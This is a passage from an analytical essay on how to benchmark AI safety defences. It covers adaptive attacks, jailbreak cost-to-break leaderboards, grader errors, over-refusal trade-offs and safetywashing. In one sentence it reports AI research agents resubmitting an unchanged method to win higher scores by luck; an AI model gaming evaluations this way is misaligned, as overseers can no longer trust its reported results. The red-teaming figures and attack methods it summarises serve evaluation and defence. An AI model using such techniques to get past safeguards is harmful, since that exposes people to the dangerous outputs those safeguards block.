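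For example, suppose a defence is proven robust on 40% of the pictures and gets 71% right under the strongest attack anyone has tried. Its true robustness is somewhere between 40% and 71%. A year later, somebody finds a stronger attack, and its accuracy under attack falls to 66%. The defence and its true robustness haven't changed, but the range has narrowed from 31 percentage points to 26.

We can prove that one defence is better than another only if their brackets don't overlap. A rival that scores 38% under attack is certainly worse than this defence, which has a proved minimum of 40%. A rival that scores 68% could be better or worse, so beating this defence's 66% doesn't show that it is better, especially if nobody has tried the new attack on it.

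RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, includes one classifier with a proved robustness of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack. Only about 40 of the 10,000 test pictures are neither proved robust nor misclassified under attack, but the classifier labels just 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The top-ranked classifier labels 93.68% of pictures correctly when they are unaltered and 73.71% under attack, but the leaderboard lists no proved lower limit for it.

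The two ends of the bracket are hard to improve together. As Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, training a classifier on attacked pictures makes it accurate but difficult to verify, while training it purely for provability makes it less accurate. The best recent methods, including their own, combine the two kinds of training.

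For language models, there is generally no useful lower limit, because proving one requires an exact description of everything the attacker may do, and nobody has a description that covers all the ways of phrasing a request. That leaves only the upper limit, which depends on how hard people have tried to break the defence.

### How image researchers came to share one set of attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. They found that seven hid the information that standard attack programs use to find weaknesses but left the weaknesses in place. By adjusting their attacks to each of these seven, they broke six completely and one partly. They noted that one successful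 attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas its developer has to show that no attack can succeed.

They also listed signs that a test is too weak. For instance, an attacker who can change a picture without limit can replace it entirely and should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means something is wrong with the attack.

Adjusting an attack to every new defence takes time and expertise. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test that needs no adjustment. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to make the classifier mislabel. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and it nearly always produced a lower score than the original paper had reported. For 13 classifiers, the score fell by more than 10%. They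 proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench then made AutoAttack the shared test. Its organisers, Croce and colleagues, run the attacks themselves and exclude three kinds of defence on which standard attacks are unreliable, such as classifiers with a random element. They acknowledge that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard. They also invite outsiders to submit results from stronger attacks, and a separate column gives the lowest score anyone has obtained for each classifier.

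That column changed the assessment of MeanSparse, a method that modifies a classifier after training. The table combines entries from RobustBench's leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 categories.

| Original classifier | Original score | With MeanSparse, standard attacks | With MeanSparse, adjusted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
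| RaWideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under the standard attacks, MeanSparse improved all three classifiers and had the highest score on both leaderboards. Under attacks adjusted to it, all three scored lower with MeanSparse than without it. This removes the evidence that MeanSparse helps, but doesn't prove that it does harm, because the original classifiers' scores are also only upper limits.

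In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 98 defended classifiers, and the top score was 73.71%. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that none of them dates from after 2024. Bunzel ranks classifiers by their AutoAttack scores, and so still names the MeanSparse version as the most robust, at 75.28%. Anyone who cites a robustness score should therefore check whether a later attack has lowered it.

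The shared test may also be too harsh. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), the permitted changes are so large that even simple programs can detect the altered pictures, so a real system could block most of them. Leaderboard scores apply to one definition of a permitted attack, which may not match what an attacker can do in practice.

### Language models under adaptive attack

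Developers of defences for language models have mostly tested them against fixed lists of prompts or general-purpose attacks that use little compute. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini (a co-author of the 2018 study) and colleagues examined how far such results can be trusted. They chose and tuned attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. They tested each defence on the benchmarks from its own paper, sometimes adding others. Some attacks came from automated searches and others from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

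Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. One adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each of two defences that a benchmark's fixed attacks had beaten as rarely as 1% of the time. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they did not merely exploit scoring errors.

These results refute the published figures but, as Nasr and colleagues say, can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks differed from one defence to another. Nasr and colleagues also allowed the attacker a great deal of computing power, so the success rates don't show how much effort an attacker would need to break each defence.

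He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive tests more directly in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested seven defences against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent reads. The fixed test had 420 cases. The adaptive test used six automated attacks on only 40 cases, because running them on all 420 would have been too expensive. For each defence, the team recorded the success rate of the most successful attack. On one target model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% in the fixed test to 41.8% in the adaptive one, and on another it rose by 11.5 points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time even against the defences that did best in the fixed test.

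Part of the increase may come from the choice of cases. The 40 were a "vulnerable subset" that the team rebuilt for each target model, so they were probably easier to attack than the average case. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have shown how much this mattered. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though. A defence that fails on 2% of 420 cases fails on about eight, so even a subset containing all eight would only give a rate of 20%. With only 40 cases, a measured rate of 50% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

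He and colleagues also built their own defence, which kept the success rate of every adaptive attack they tried below 10%. Most of the 12 defences in the 2025 study had equally good figures at first, so other teams need to test this one before anyone relies on it.

A model can do better on a test in which the attacker responds to it than on a test of single prompts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 commercial models by Cisco, a company that sells security products. Cisco used both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker could react to refusals. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate on single prompts but a rate of only about 8% in conversations,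 the lowest of all 15 models. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also send a single prompt and stop, so the best conversational attack can't be weaker than the best single prompt. Cisco's conversations must therefore have missed some attacks that were among its single prompts. A record of the model's robustness should combine the successes from both tests.

A benchmark with adaptive attackers has to limit the resources they can use, as it does for the developers of interventions. The rules should state how many attempts and how much computing power or expert time an attacker gets, and whether the attacker can see inside the model or only read its replies. Otherwise a defence may come first because its attackers were less skilled or gave up sooner.

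### Cost to break

Recording only whether a defence failed tells readers very little if every defence eventually fails. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every system tested was eventually broken. For some models, however, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, an improvement that a yes-or-no result would not show.

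FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures the cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, which combine in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on four leading models, using harmful requests from five areas, including chemical weapons and hacking. An experienced tester put together another 500 combinations.

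To save money, each combination was first tested on only eight requests from an area. Combinations that worked on at least half of them were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on all 72 requests for that area. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
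|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The first two costs are the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Division doesn't work for the other two models, because the number found was zero. The $14,200 is a statistical estimate, not money the team spent. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. So after 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000, and that a random search would need more than 333 attempts on average to find a success. Multiplying that minimum by the cost of each attempt gives a minimum average cost.

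This figure is a lower bound only for drawing combinations at random from this pool. An attacker could succeed for less by using other components, or by revising each attempt after seeing the model's reply, a method the study deliberately left out. The search method made a large difference on Grok 4.5, where about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The shared figure of $14,200 doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally secure, because if the search has no successes against either model, both can get the same minimum even if one is much more secure.

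The costs for the two weaker models support a firmer conclusion. If one method finds a universal jailbreak for $58 on average, the cheapest method can't cost more than that, at least for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools.

The dollar amounts depend on assumptions about how the attacker works. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops after confirming a success on about 100 requests. For Grok 4.5, this cost was $102 to $206, depending on the area, or $719 to $954 if the attacker skipped the cheap first screening. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. The models ranked in the same order under all the assumptions tested, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

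Grading errors probably make the weaker models look slightly better than they are. People checked 600 replies and found that the automatic graders had missed 24% of the real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would seem to work on about 69%, which is too few to count as universal. The same check covered 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models and found no real successes among them.

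Other organisations measure effort in different units. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker reports how often prompt injection succeeds against a model within 15 attacks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from 2.3% to 94.3%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak from zero to three for how easy it is to discover. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026.

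Nasr and colleagues deliberately left the attacker's effort out of their study. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the way good encryption is if an attacker can overcome it with a day of computing on ordinary hardware. This is the right standard when one person can find a jailbreak and thousands can copy it. Effort matters more when each attacker has to start from scratch, or when hours of failed attempts give the provider time to notice the attacker and close the account.

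### The case for fixed tests as a minimum standard

FAR.AI's test is fixed in that none of its attacks changes in response to the model's replies. Its developers present it as a minimum standard, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a good result as "not a certificate of safety". A poor result is much more informative, because other companies already use publicly described methods to defend their models against the same attacks.

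This difference arises because robustness is defined as a minimum. A defence that scores 30% on a list of old prompts has a robustness of at most 30%, whatever further tests show, while one that scores 99% could have any robustness up to 99%.

Fixed tests also need fewer resources and are easy to repeat. He et al. tested 420 cases with fixed attacks but only 40 with adaptive ones, and a competition with 500 people is hard to organise for every new version of a filter. A fixed set lets two laboratories use the same attacks, while the result of an adaptive test depends partly on the attacker's skill. A fixed set can also show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. Comparing scores with and without known attacks gives a simple measure of how much those attacks weaken a system, which MLCommons reports as a "resilience gap".

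The main danger is that developers will prepare for the test. Timm and colleagues expect companies to block the exact wording of widely shared prompts, so they wrote new versions of the published methods. A benchmark's host can also draw a new random sample from the same pool of components for each round of testing. Results from different rounds would be roughly comparable, and a developer could not pass by memorising the previous sample.

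Fixed tests are also useful for choosing which defences to put through an expensive adaptive test, provided the host sets the pass mark in advance. If a hospital needs a defence that holds in at least 95% of cases, it can safely reject one that scores 80% on old attacks. Keeping only the top three scorers is riskier, because the fourth may hold up better than they do against new attacks.

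## Turning outcomes into a score

A safety test produces many replies, whether its attacks are fixed or adaptive. To rank the interventions, the benchmark's host has to grade each reply, turn the grades into a score for each intervention on each instance, and combine the scores across instances. How the host does this can change which intervention ranks first.

### Errors by the grader

Language models now do much of the grading, because people are too slow and expensive to read every reply. A grader of this kind misses some real failures and flags some acceptable replies. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it passes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for how the two affect a score. Applied to failures, it is

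measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies. If the untreated model fails 40% of the time and intervention A lowers this to 10%, the measured failure rates are 35% and 12.5%. The measured improvement is therefore 22.5 percentage points, although the true improvement is 30.

The host can correct for this by having people label a sample of the replies, estimating the grader's error rates from those labels, and solving for the true rate:

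true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the correction recovers 40% and 10%. The estimated error rates are uncertain, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that reflects the size of both the test and the labelled sample. The divisor, here 0.75, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad replies equally often. When it is close to 0, the correction magnifies small errors in the estimates.

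If the grader makes the same errors on every model, even uncorrected scores rank the interventions correctly, apart from chance. But an intervention changes how a model writes, which can change the grader's errors. For example, intervention B might leave a true failure rate of 20% but make the model add apologies to its harmful answers, so that the grader catches only 30% of them. B's measured rate would be 10%, which looks better than A's 12.5%. Correcting both scores with the error rates estimated from A's replies would give 6.7% for B and 10% for A, which widens B's false lead.

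Fiedler found a real case of this with biology questions from an exam-style benchmark. One grader had a Youden's index of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, and applying the same correction to both produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. It is safer to label some replies from every treated model, though each added intervention then requires more labelling.

Error rates can be very high when automatic graders judge replies from models under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people labelled 6,642 replies that the grader StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437 (22%). Their standard was not especially strict, since they counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. On a balanced subset of these replies, four other graders did little better than chance.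 They would do better on a full set of replies, which would include the obvious refusals that StrongREJECT had not flagged. Using several graders together didn't solve the problem, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

False alarms matter most when an attacker gets many tries. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and succeeds if the grader flags any of the replies. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 1,000 will almost certainly make at least one such mistake over 10,000 replies, so a model that never fails could have an attack success rate near 100%. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed. On one model, this turned Best-of-N from the strongest attack into the weakest. They suggest collecting several flagged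 replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

Defences that generate many replies and return the highest-scoring one have a similar weakness. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) consider a case where 1% of replies are unsafe but pass the safety filter and outscore every safe reply. They calculate that choosing the highest-scoring of 100 replies would then give an unsafe one about 63% of the time.

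### One name for several quantities

Even with perfect graders, two teams can publish scores that look comparable but measure different things. Solanke's catalogue of 195 benchmarks records how each one defines its metrics. Some benchmarks use names related to "attack success rate" for a count of every successful jailbreak, while others use them for a count of distinct strategies, a grade of severity, or a measure of how far a defence reduces the attacker's success. A "safety score" can be the share of cases in which a model keeps a secret, a score for safety tailored to the individual user, or a weighted score for medical safety. A high "refusal rate" is good if the requests are harmful and bad if they are harmless.

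For example, a team attacks each of 100 requests ten times, and 60 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 30 requests. The attack success rate is 6% per attempt or 30% per request. If the untreated model failed on 60 of the requests, the team could also report that its defence is 50% effective. A reader who sees "6%" in one paper and "30%" in another may think the first defence is five times as good, when the two could be identical.

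The catalogue shows that such conflicts occur, but Solanke has not counted how often. As a low-effort remedy, Solanke proposes that every benchmark publish the exact meaning of each metric, including who or what does the judging and how the results are combined.

### How bad and how common a harm is

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Such a rate gives an offensive joke the same weight as working instructions for a poison. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels, for instance with earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

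The justification matters because the spacing between levels can change the result of a comparison. In a benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues used four clinical levels of need, from 0 to 3, and asked experts how much weight each deserved. Their answers gave weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. If one intervention fails in six scenarios at level 1 and another fails in two at level 3, adding up the levels gives 6 for both. With the experts' weights, the totals are 0.6 and 2, so the second intervention is more than three times as bad.

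Pass/fail rates also ignore how often each kind of request comes up. For each category of request, Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the share that a model fails to refuse by the category's share of real queries. The table applies their method to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with query shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their summary table lists the refusal rate for violence under sexual content and vice versa, so the figures here come from their appendix.

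| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, but unrefused sexual requests would occur about 1,000 times as often as unrefused requests about self-harm.

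This weighting preserves the ranking of models within a category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. The ranking can change when the categories are added up, although Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves it. Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1% of requests on a plain average of the four categories, and the smaller Llama 3 model refuses 82.9%. But the weighted totals are about 20,000 unrefused requests per million queries for Opus and 13,700 for Llama, because Opus is less likely to refuse sexual content, the most common type.

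This doesn't make Llama the safer model, because one reply that helps somebody hurt people may matter more than thousands of explicit stories. A full estimate of risk has to combine frequency and severity, and both are uncertain. WildChat's users may also differ from those of the system in question.

Estimates of total harm can also depend on factors unrelated to the model. In the mental-health benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury. The estimated burden of harm was still 14 times as large for the GPT model, mainly because far more teenagers use it. This estimate may help a regulator decide where to look first. When several interventions are applied to one target model, the number of users is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the comparison, but the mix of requests still does.

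### How much of a difference is chance

In Yu and colleagues' review, 94% of the benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer rather than in the scores. Testing interventions on the same target model and cases can reduce the uncertainty considerably at no extra cost.

Suppose intervention A fails on 30 of 200 cases and B fails on 20. If they were tested on separate sets of cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.5 to 11.5 percentage points, so B's lead could be luck. But if they were tested on the same cases and both failed on 18 of them, A alone failed on 12 and B alone on two. The shared failures, which mostly reflect how hard those cases are, cancel out. The interval is then about 1.4 to 8.6 points, and B's lead is unlikely to be luck. A benchmark should therefore publish the result for every case, because this interval can't be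 calculated from the two totals alone.

Pairing does not reduce variation between training runs. Suppose three runs of procedure A, differing only in random seed, give failure rates of 6%, 10% and 17%, while three runs of B give 9%, 10% and 11%. A team that trained one model with each procedure could find A ahead by five percentage points or B ahead by eight. Thousands more test cases would only make the measurements of those two models more precise. The team would need more training runs to find out which procedure is better on average.

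When scores vary by chance, repeated submissions can also raise the best score without any improvement in the method. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI research agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck.

### Rare failures

A perfect result on a small test is weak evidence that failures are very rare. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all 200 independent cases is (1 − p)^200. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so zero failures in 200 cases excludes only rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 1.4% would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score, yet would fail about 14,000 times in a million similar requests. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect result is about 3 divided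 by the number of cases, so excluding rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure.

Asking each question once can also hide failures, because a model may give a different answer the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful queries to five models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. When it answered each query 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The number of repetitions also affected the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 repetitions.

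These figures should be read with some caution because the grader was StrongREJECT, whose flags people mostly rejected in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. With 10,000 answers per query, there are many chances for a false alarm, so the 74% is probably too high by an unknown amount.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query also takes too much computation for routine use, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut based on importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered model would.

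If the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered version gives it once in ten, a sample of 500 answers from the original would most likely contain none. The same number from the altered version would contain about 50. Each counts for one thousandth, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In tests, this method matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internals, and any grading errors carry over into the estimate.

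Rewording a query slightly can affect the risk of a harmful answer more than repeating it. When the model Phi-4 was asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%. Angell and colleagues therefore estimated the risk for thousands of reworded queries and used 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the rest. In the basic calculation, if one query in 1,000 has a dangerously high chance of a harmful answer, the probability of receiving at least one such query in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The predictions were reliable for queries of the same kind, but real users may ask quite different questions.

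### The cost of safety

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that forcing refusals makes even a model with no safety training look safe. Useful interventions often have similar but smaller drawbacks. In tests for *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), the defence Self-Defend made models safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. Another defence, SmoothLLM, needed much more computing power.

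A joint score gives credit only when a model is both safe and helpful. *NESSiE* (Bertram and Geiping, 2026) uses tests in which the same instructions apply to at least two requests. The model must withhold something in one, such as a password from someone without authorisation, and provide it in the other. It passes only if it gets both right. GPT-OSS 20B had the best score on safety alone, 97.4%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best joint score, 95.2% against 93.4% for GPT-OSS 20B. The grader searches for the secret word, which avoids the errors of AI graders. It also counts a refusal as a failure if the model quotes the password while declining to reveal it, which is correct because the user then has the password.

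Averaging safety and helpfulness is much more lenient. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) compared versions of the software that surrounds a model, scoring them half on refusing unsafe requests and half on complying with safe ones. Refusing everything or complying with everything earns 0.5 on this scale, but either would earn zero on a joint score like NESSiE's. A system designed only for accuracy scored 0.569, barely better than those two extremes.

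Another remedy is a capability check, which rejects any intervention that damages the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues, for instance, test knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. This catches interventions that break the model, but it counts any harm that passes the check as zero. It can also miss excessive refusal, because a model may do well on a mathematics test and still refuse many harmless requests. *ShallowDefend* plotted safety against helpfulness instead, because the methods it compared all had almost the same general performance.

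Such a plot shows the Pareto front, the interventions that no other intervention beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The following table gives some of Zhang and colleagues' results for defences of Vicuna. It leaves out Prompt Guard, which did at least as well as every other defence on both measures and so would be the only defence on the front.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests answered |
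|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 64.9% | 94.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | 85.2% | 80.0% |
| Robust Aligned | 88.2% | 6.8% |

All three defences are on the front, but the untreated model isn't, because the perplexity filter stops more attacks without blocking any more harmless requests. Drawing a front doesn't require assuming how much helpfulness a given gain in safety is worth, but for the same reason the front doesn't exclude Robust Aligned, which few people would want to use.

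Hypervolume turns a front into a single number. With two measures, it is the area between the results and a chosen reference point, and for one intervention that area is a rectangle. If the reference point is zero on both measures, Safe Unlearning scores 0.852 × 0.800 = 0.68 and the perplexity filter scores 0.649 × 0.948 = 0.62. If the host requires defences to answer at least 60% of harmless requests and raises the reference point on that measure to 0.6, Safe Unlearning scores 0.852 × 0.200 = 0.17 and the filter scores 0.649 × 0.348 = 0.23, so the filter ranks higher even though neither defence has changed.

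This sensitivity is well known in optimisation. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common approach, which places the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the front. A new entrant can then move the point and change everyone else's score. *APEX* (2026) instead uses the untreated model as the reference point, which makes the gains from training easy to see. But it would give all three defences in the table a score of zero, because none of them answers more harmless requests than the untreated model. A benchmark for interventions that reduce helpfulness needs a reference point below the untreated model's helpfulness, and the host should fix it before anyone submits a result.

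Hypervolume is most useful for interventions with an adjustable strength, which produce a curve of results. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) tested 12 combinations of settings and applied its method to trained models three times, with different random seeds. On requests for adult content, the method raised the average hypervolume from 0.85 to 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A comparison at a single setting might have depended on the choice of setting. Mukherjee and Tanjim measured accuracy, safety and the amount of text processed. Their system had a hypervolume of 0.481, compared with 0.362 for the one designed only for accuracy.

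For a single intervention at a fixed strength, the two original rates are more informative than any of these scores, and readers can weight them differently. If a ranking requires one number, a joint score is easier to interpret than a hypervolume, provided the test cases come in matching pairs.

### Combining results from several instances

An intervention that works well on one target model may do poorly on another. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, PriorityGoal was the best defence tested on a DeepSeek model, which accepted 7.5% of unsafe requests with it in place. With the same defence, a Llama model accepted 25.6% and a Qwen model 18.6%. A benchmark with several instances therefore needs a rule for combining their results, and the choice of rule can determine which intervention ranks first. The table shows invented failure rates for three interventions on four instances.

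| Intervention | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4% | 4% | 4% | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| Y | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Z | 2% | 2% | 2% | 40% | 11.5% | 40% |

X has the best mean and Y has the best worst case, while Z is the best on three of the four instances.

Performance profiles, which Dolan and Moré introduced in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002), are a standard way to compare optimisation programs. They divide each method's result on an instance by the best result any method achieved on it. The profile then gives, for every factor, the share of instances on which the method came within that factor of the best. Suppose methods X, Y and Z are run on four instances. Z matches the best result on three of them, Y on one and X on none, so Z ranks first if methods must equal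 the best. If they only have to come within a factor of two, X ranks first because it does so on all four instances, while Z still does so on three and Y on one.

Profiles keep one very hard instance from dominating the result, as it can with a mean. But they were designed for quantities such as running time, and they work less well for failure rates. If the best intervention has no failures, the ratio requires division by zero. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% also counts as much as one from 20% to 40%, although the second adds 200 times as many failures.

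The order of two methods in a profile can also depend on a third. In the example, Y equals the best result more often than X does. Without Z, X has the best result on three instances and Y on one, so X moves ahead of Y, although neither method's results have changed. The mean and the worst case don't have this problem.

The right rule for combining results depends on what the instances represent. If they stand for different groups of ordinary users, a mean weighted by the size of each group estimates how many failures will occur. If an attacker can choose among them, the worst case is the relevant figure, for the same reason that robustness is defined as a minimum. A profile is reasonable when the instances use scales that can't be averaged. Since readers may have different purposes, the host should publish the table of individual results along with any combined score.

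### Safety scores that track general capability

Some tests meant to measure safety mostly measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave a set of language models a dozen tests of general ability and combined the results into one capability score per model. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, which gives a sense of what counts as high.

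About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge. Resistance to jailbreaks written by people had a correlation of −31.4%, so more capable models did slightly worse. The correlation was −66.8% for resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. For example, a company could train a larger model, get a better score on TruthfulQA and announce that its product had become safer.

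One objection is that a safety property still matters even if it improves with capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods may well cause less harm, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that safety and capability are intertwined, but argue that if ordinary progress is likely to solve a problem, safety researchers should work on others. This argument is about priorities, and it depends on the trend continuing. Others reply that alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its operators intend) will still need separate work, because a system's abilities may carry over to new situations when its intended goals do not. Ren and colleagues answer that if such failures persist in more capable models, a benchmark whose scores rise with capability isn't measuring them.

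A correlation across models also can't show what a particular intervention does. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from the actual outcome. The score depends on both whether the model is right about as often as it expects to be and how well it can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of whether models are right as often as they expect. Ren and colleagues consider the Brier score highly misleading for comparing different models, but say it may work for comparing ways to improve a single model's confidence estimates.

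Later benchmarks were designed to separate the two in other ways. *SafeArena* (2025) tests AI agents that use websites, and pairs each harmful task with a similar safe one. Its normalised safety score counts only the pairs in which the agent completed the safe task, so an agent gets no credit for failing at a harmful task it lacked the ability to do. If an agent completes 20 of 100 safe tasks and 10 of the 20 matching harmful ones, its normalised score is 50%, even if it completed only 10% of all the harmful tasks.

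In NESSiE's results, the weakest models did worst, but newer models were not always better. The small, old Llama 2 7B had a joint score of 17.7%, far below the leading models. GPT-5.2 scored 87.5%, lower than its predecessor GPT-5, which scored 92.6%.

Fixing the target model removes the most obvious route to safetywashing, because nobody can win by starting from a larger model. Ren and colleagues considered this rule but thought it too weak, because researchers had ignored similar norms once a metric became popular. Their concern applies when each team is free to ignore the rule, but a host that supplies the target model and scores the results itself can enforce it.

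An intervention may improve a safety score by making the model more capable. Extra training on facts would probably raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model more honest, and a filter built on a much stronger model adds that model's abilities to the system. Limits on data and computing power reduce this effect. Reporting the change in general ability next to the change in safety helps to detect it, whereas a check only for capability losses would miss a large gain.

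## Measuring progress towards a perfect score

The simplest reference for a safety score is the top of its scale. If the score is the share of test cases that a model handles properly, no intervention can get more than 1, so a benchmark's host can use 1 as the reference optimum without searching for the best result or proving a bound. Headroom closed is the share of the distance from the baseline to that optimum that an intervention covers:

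headroom closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline).

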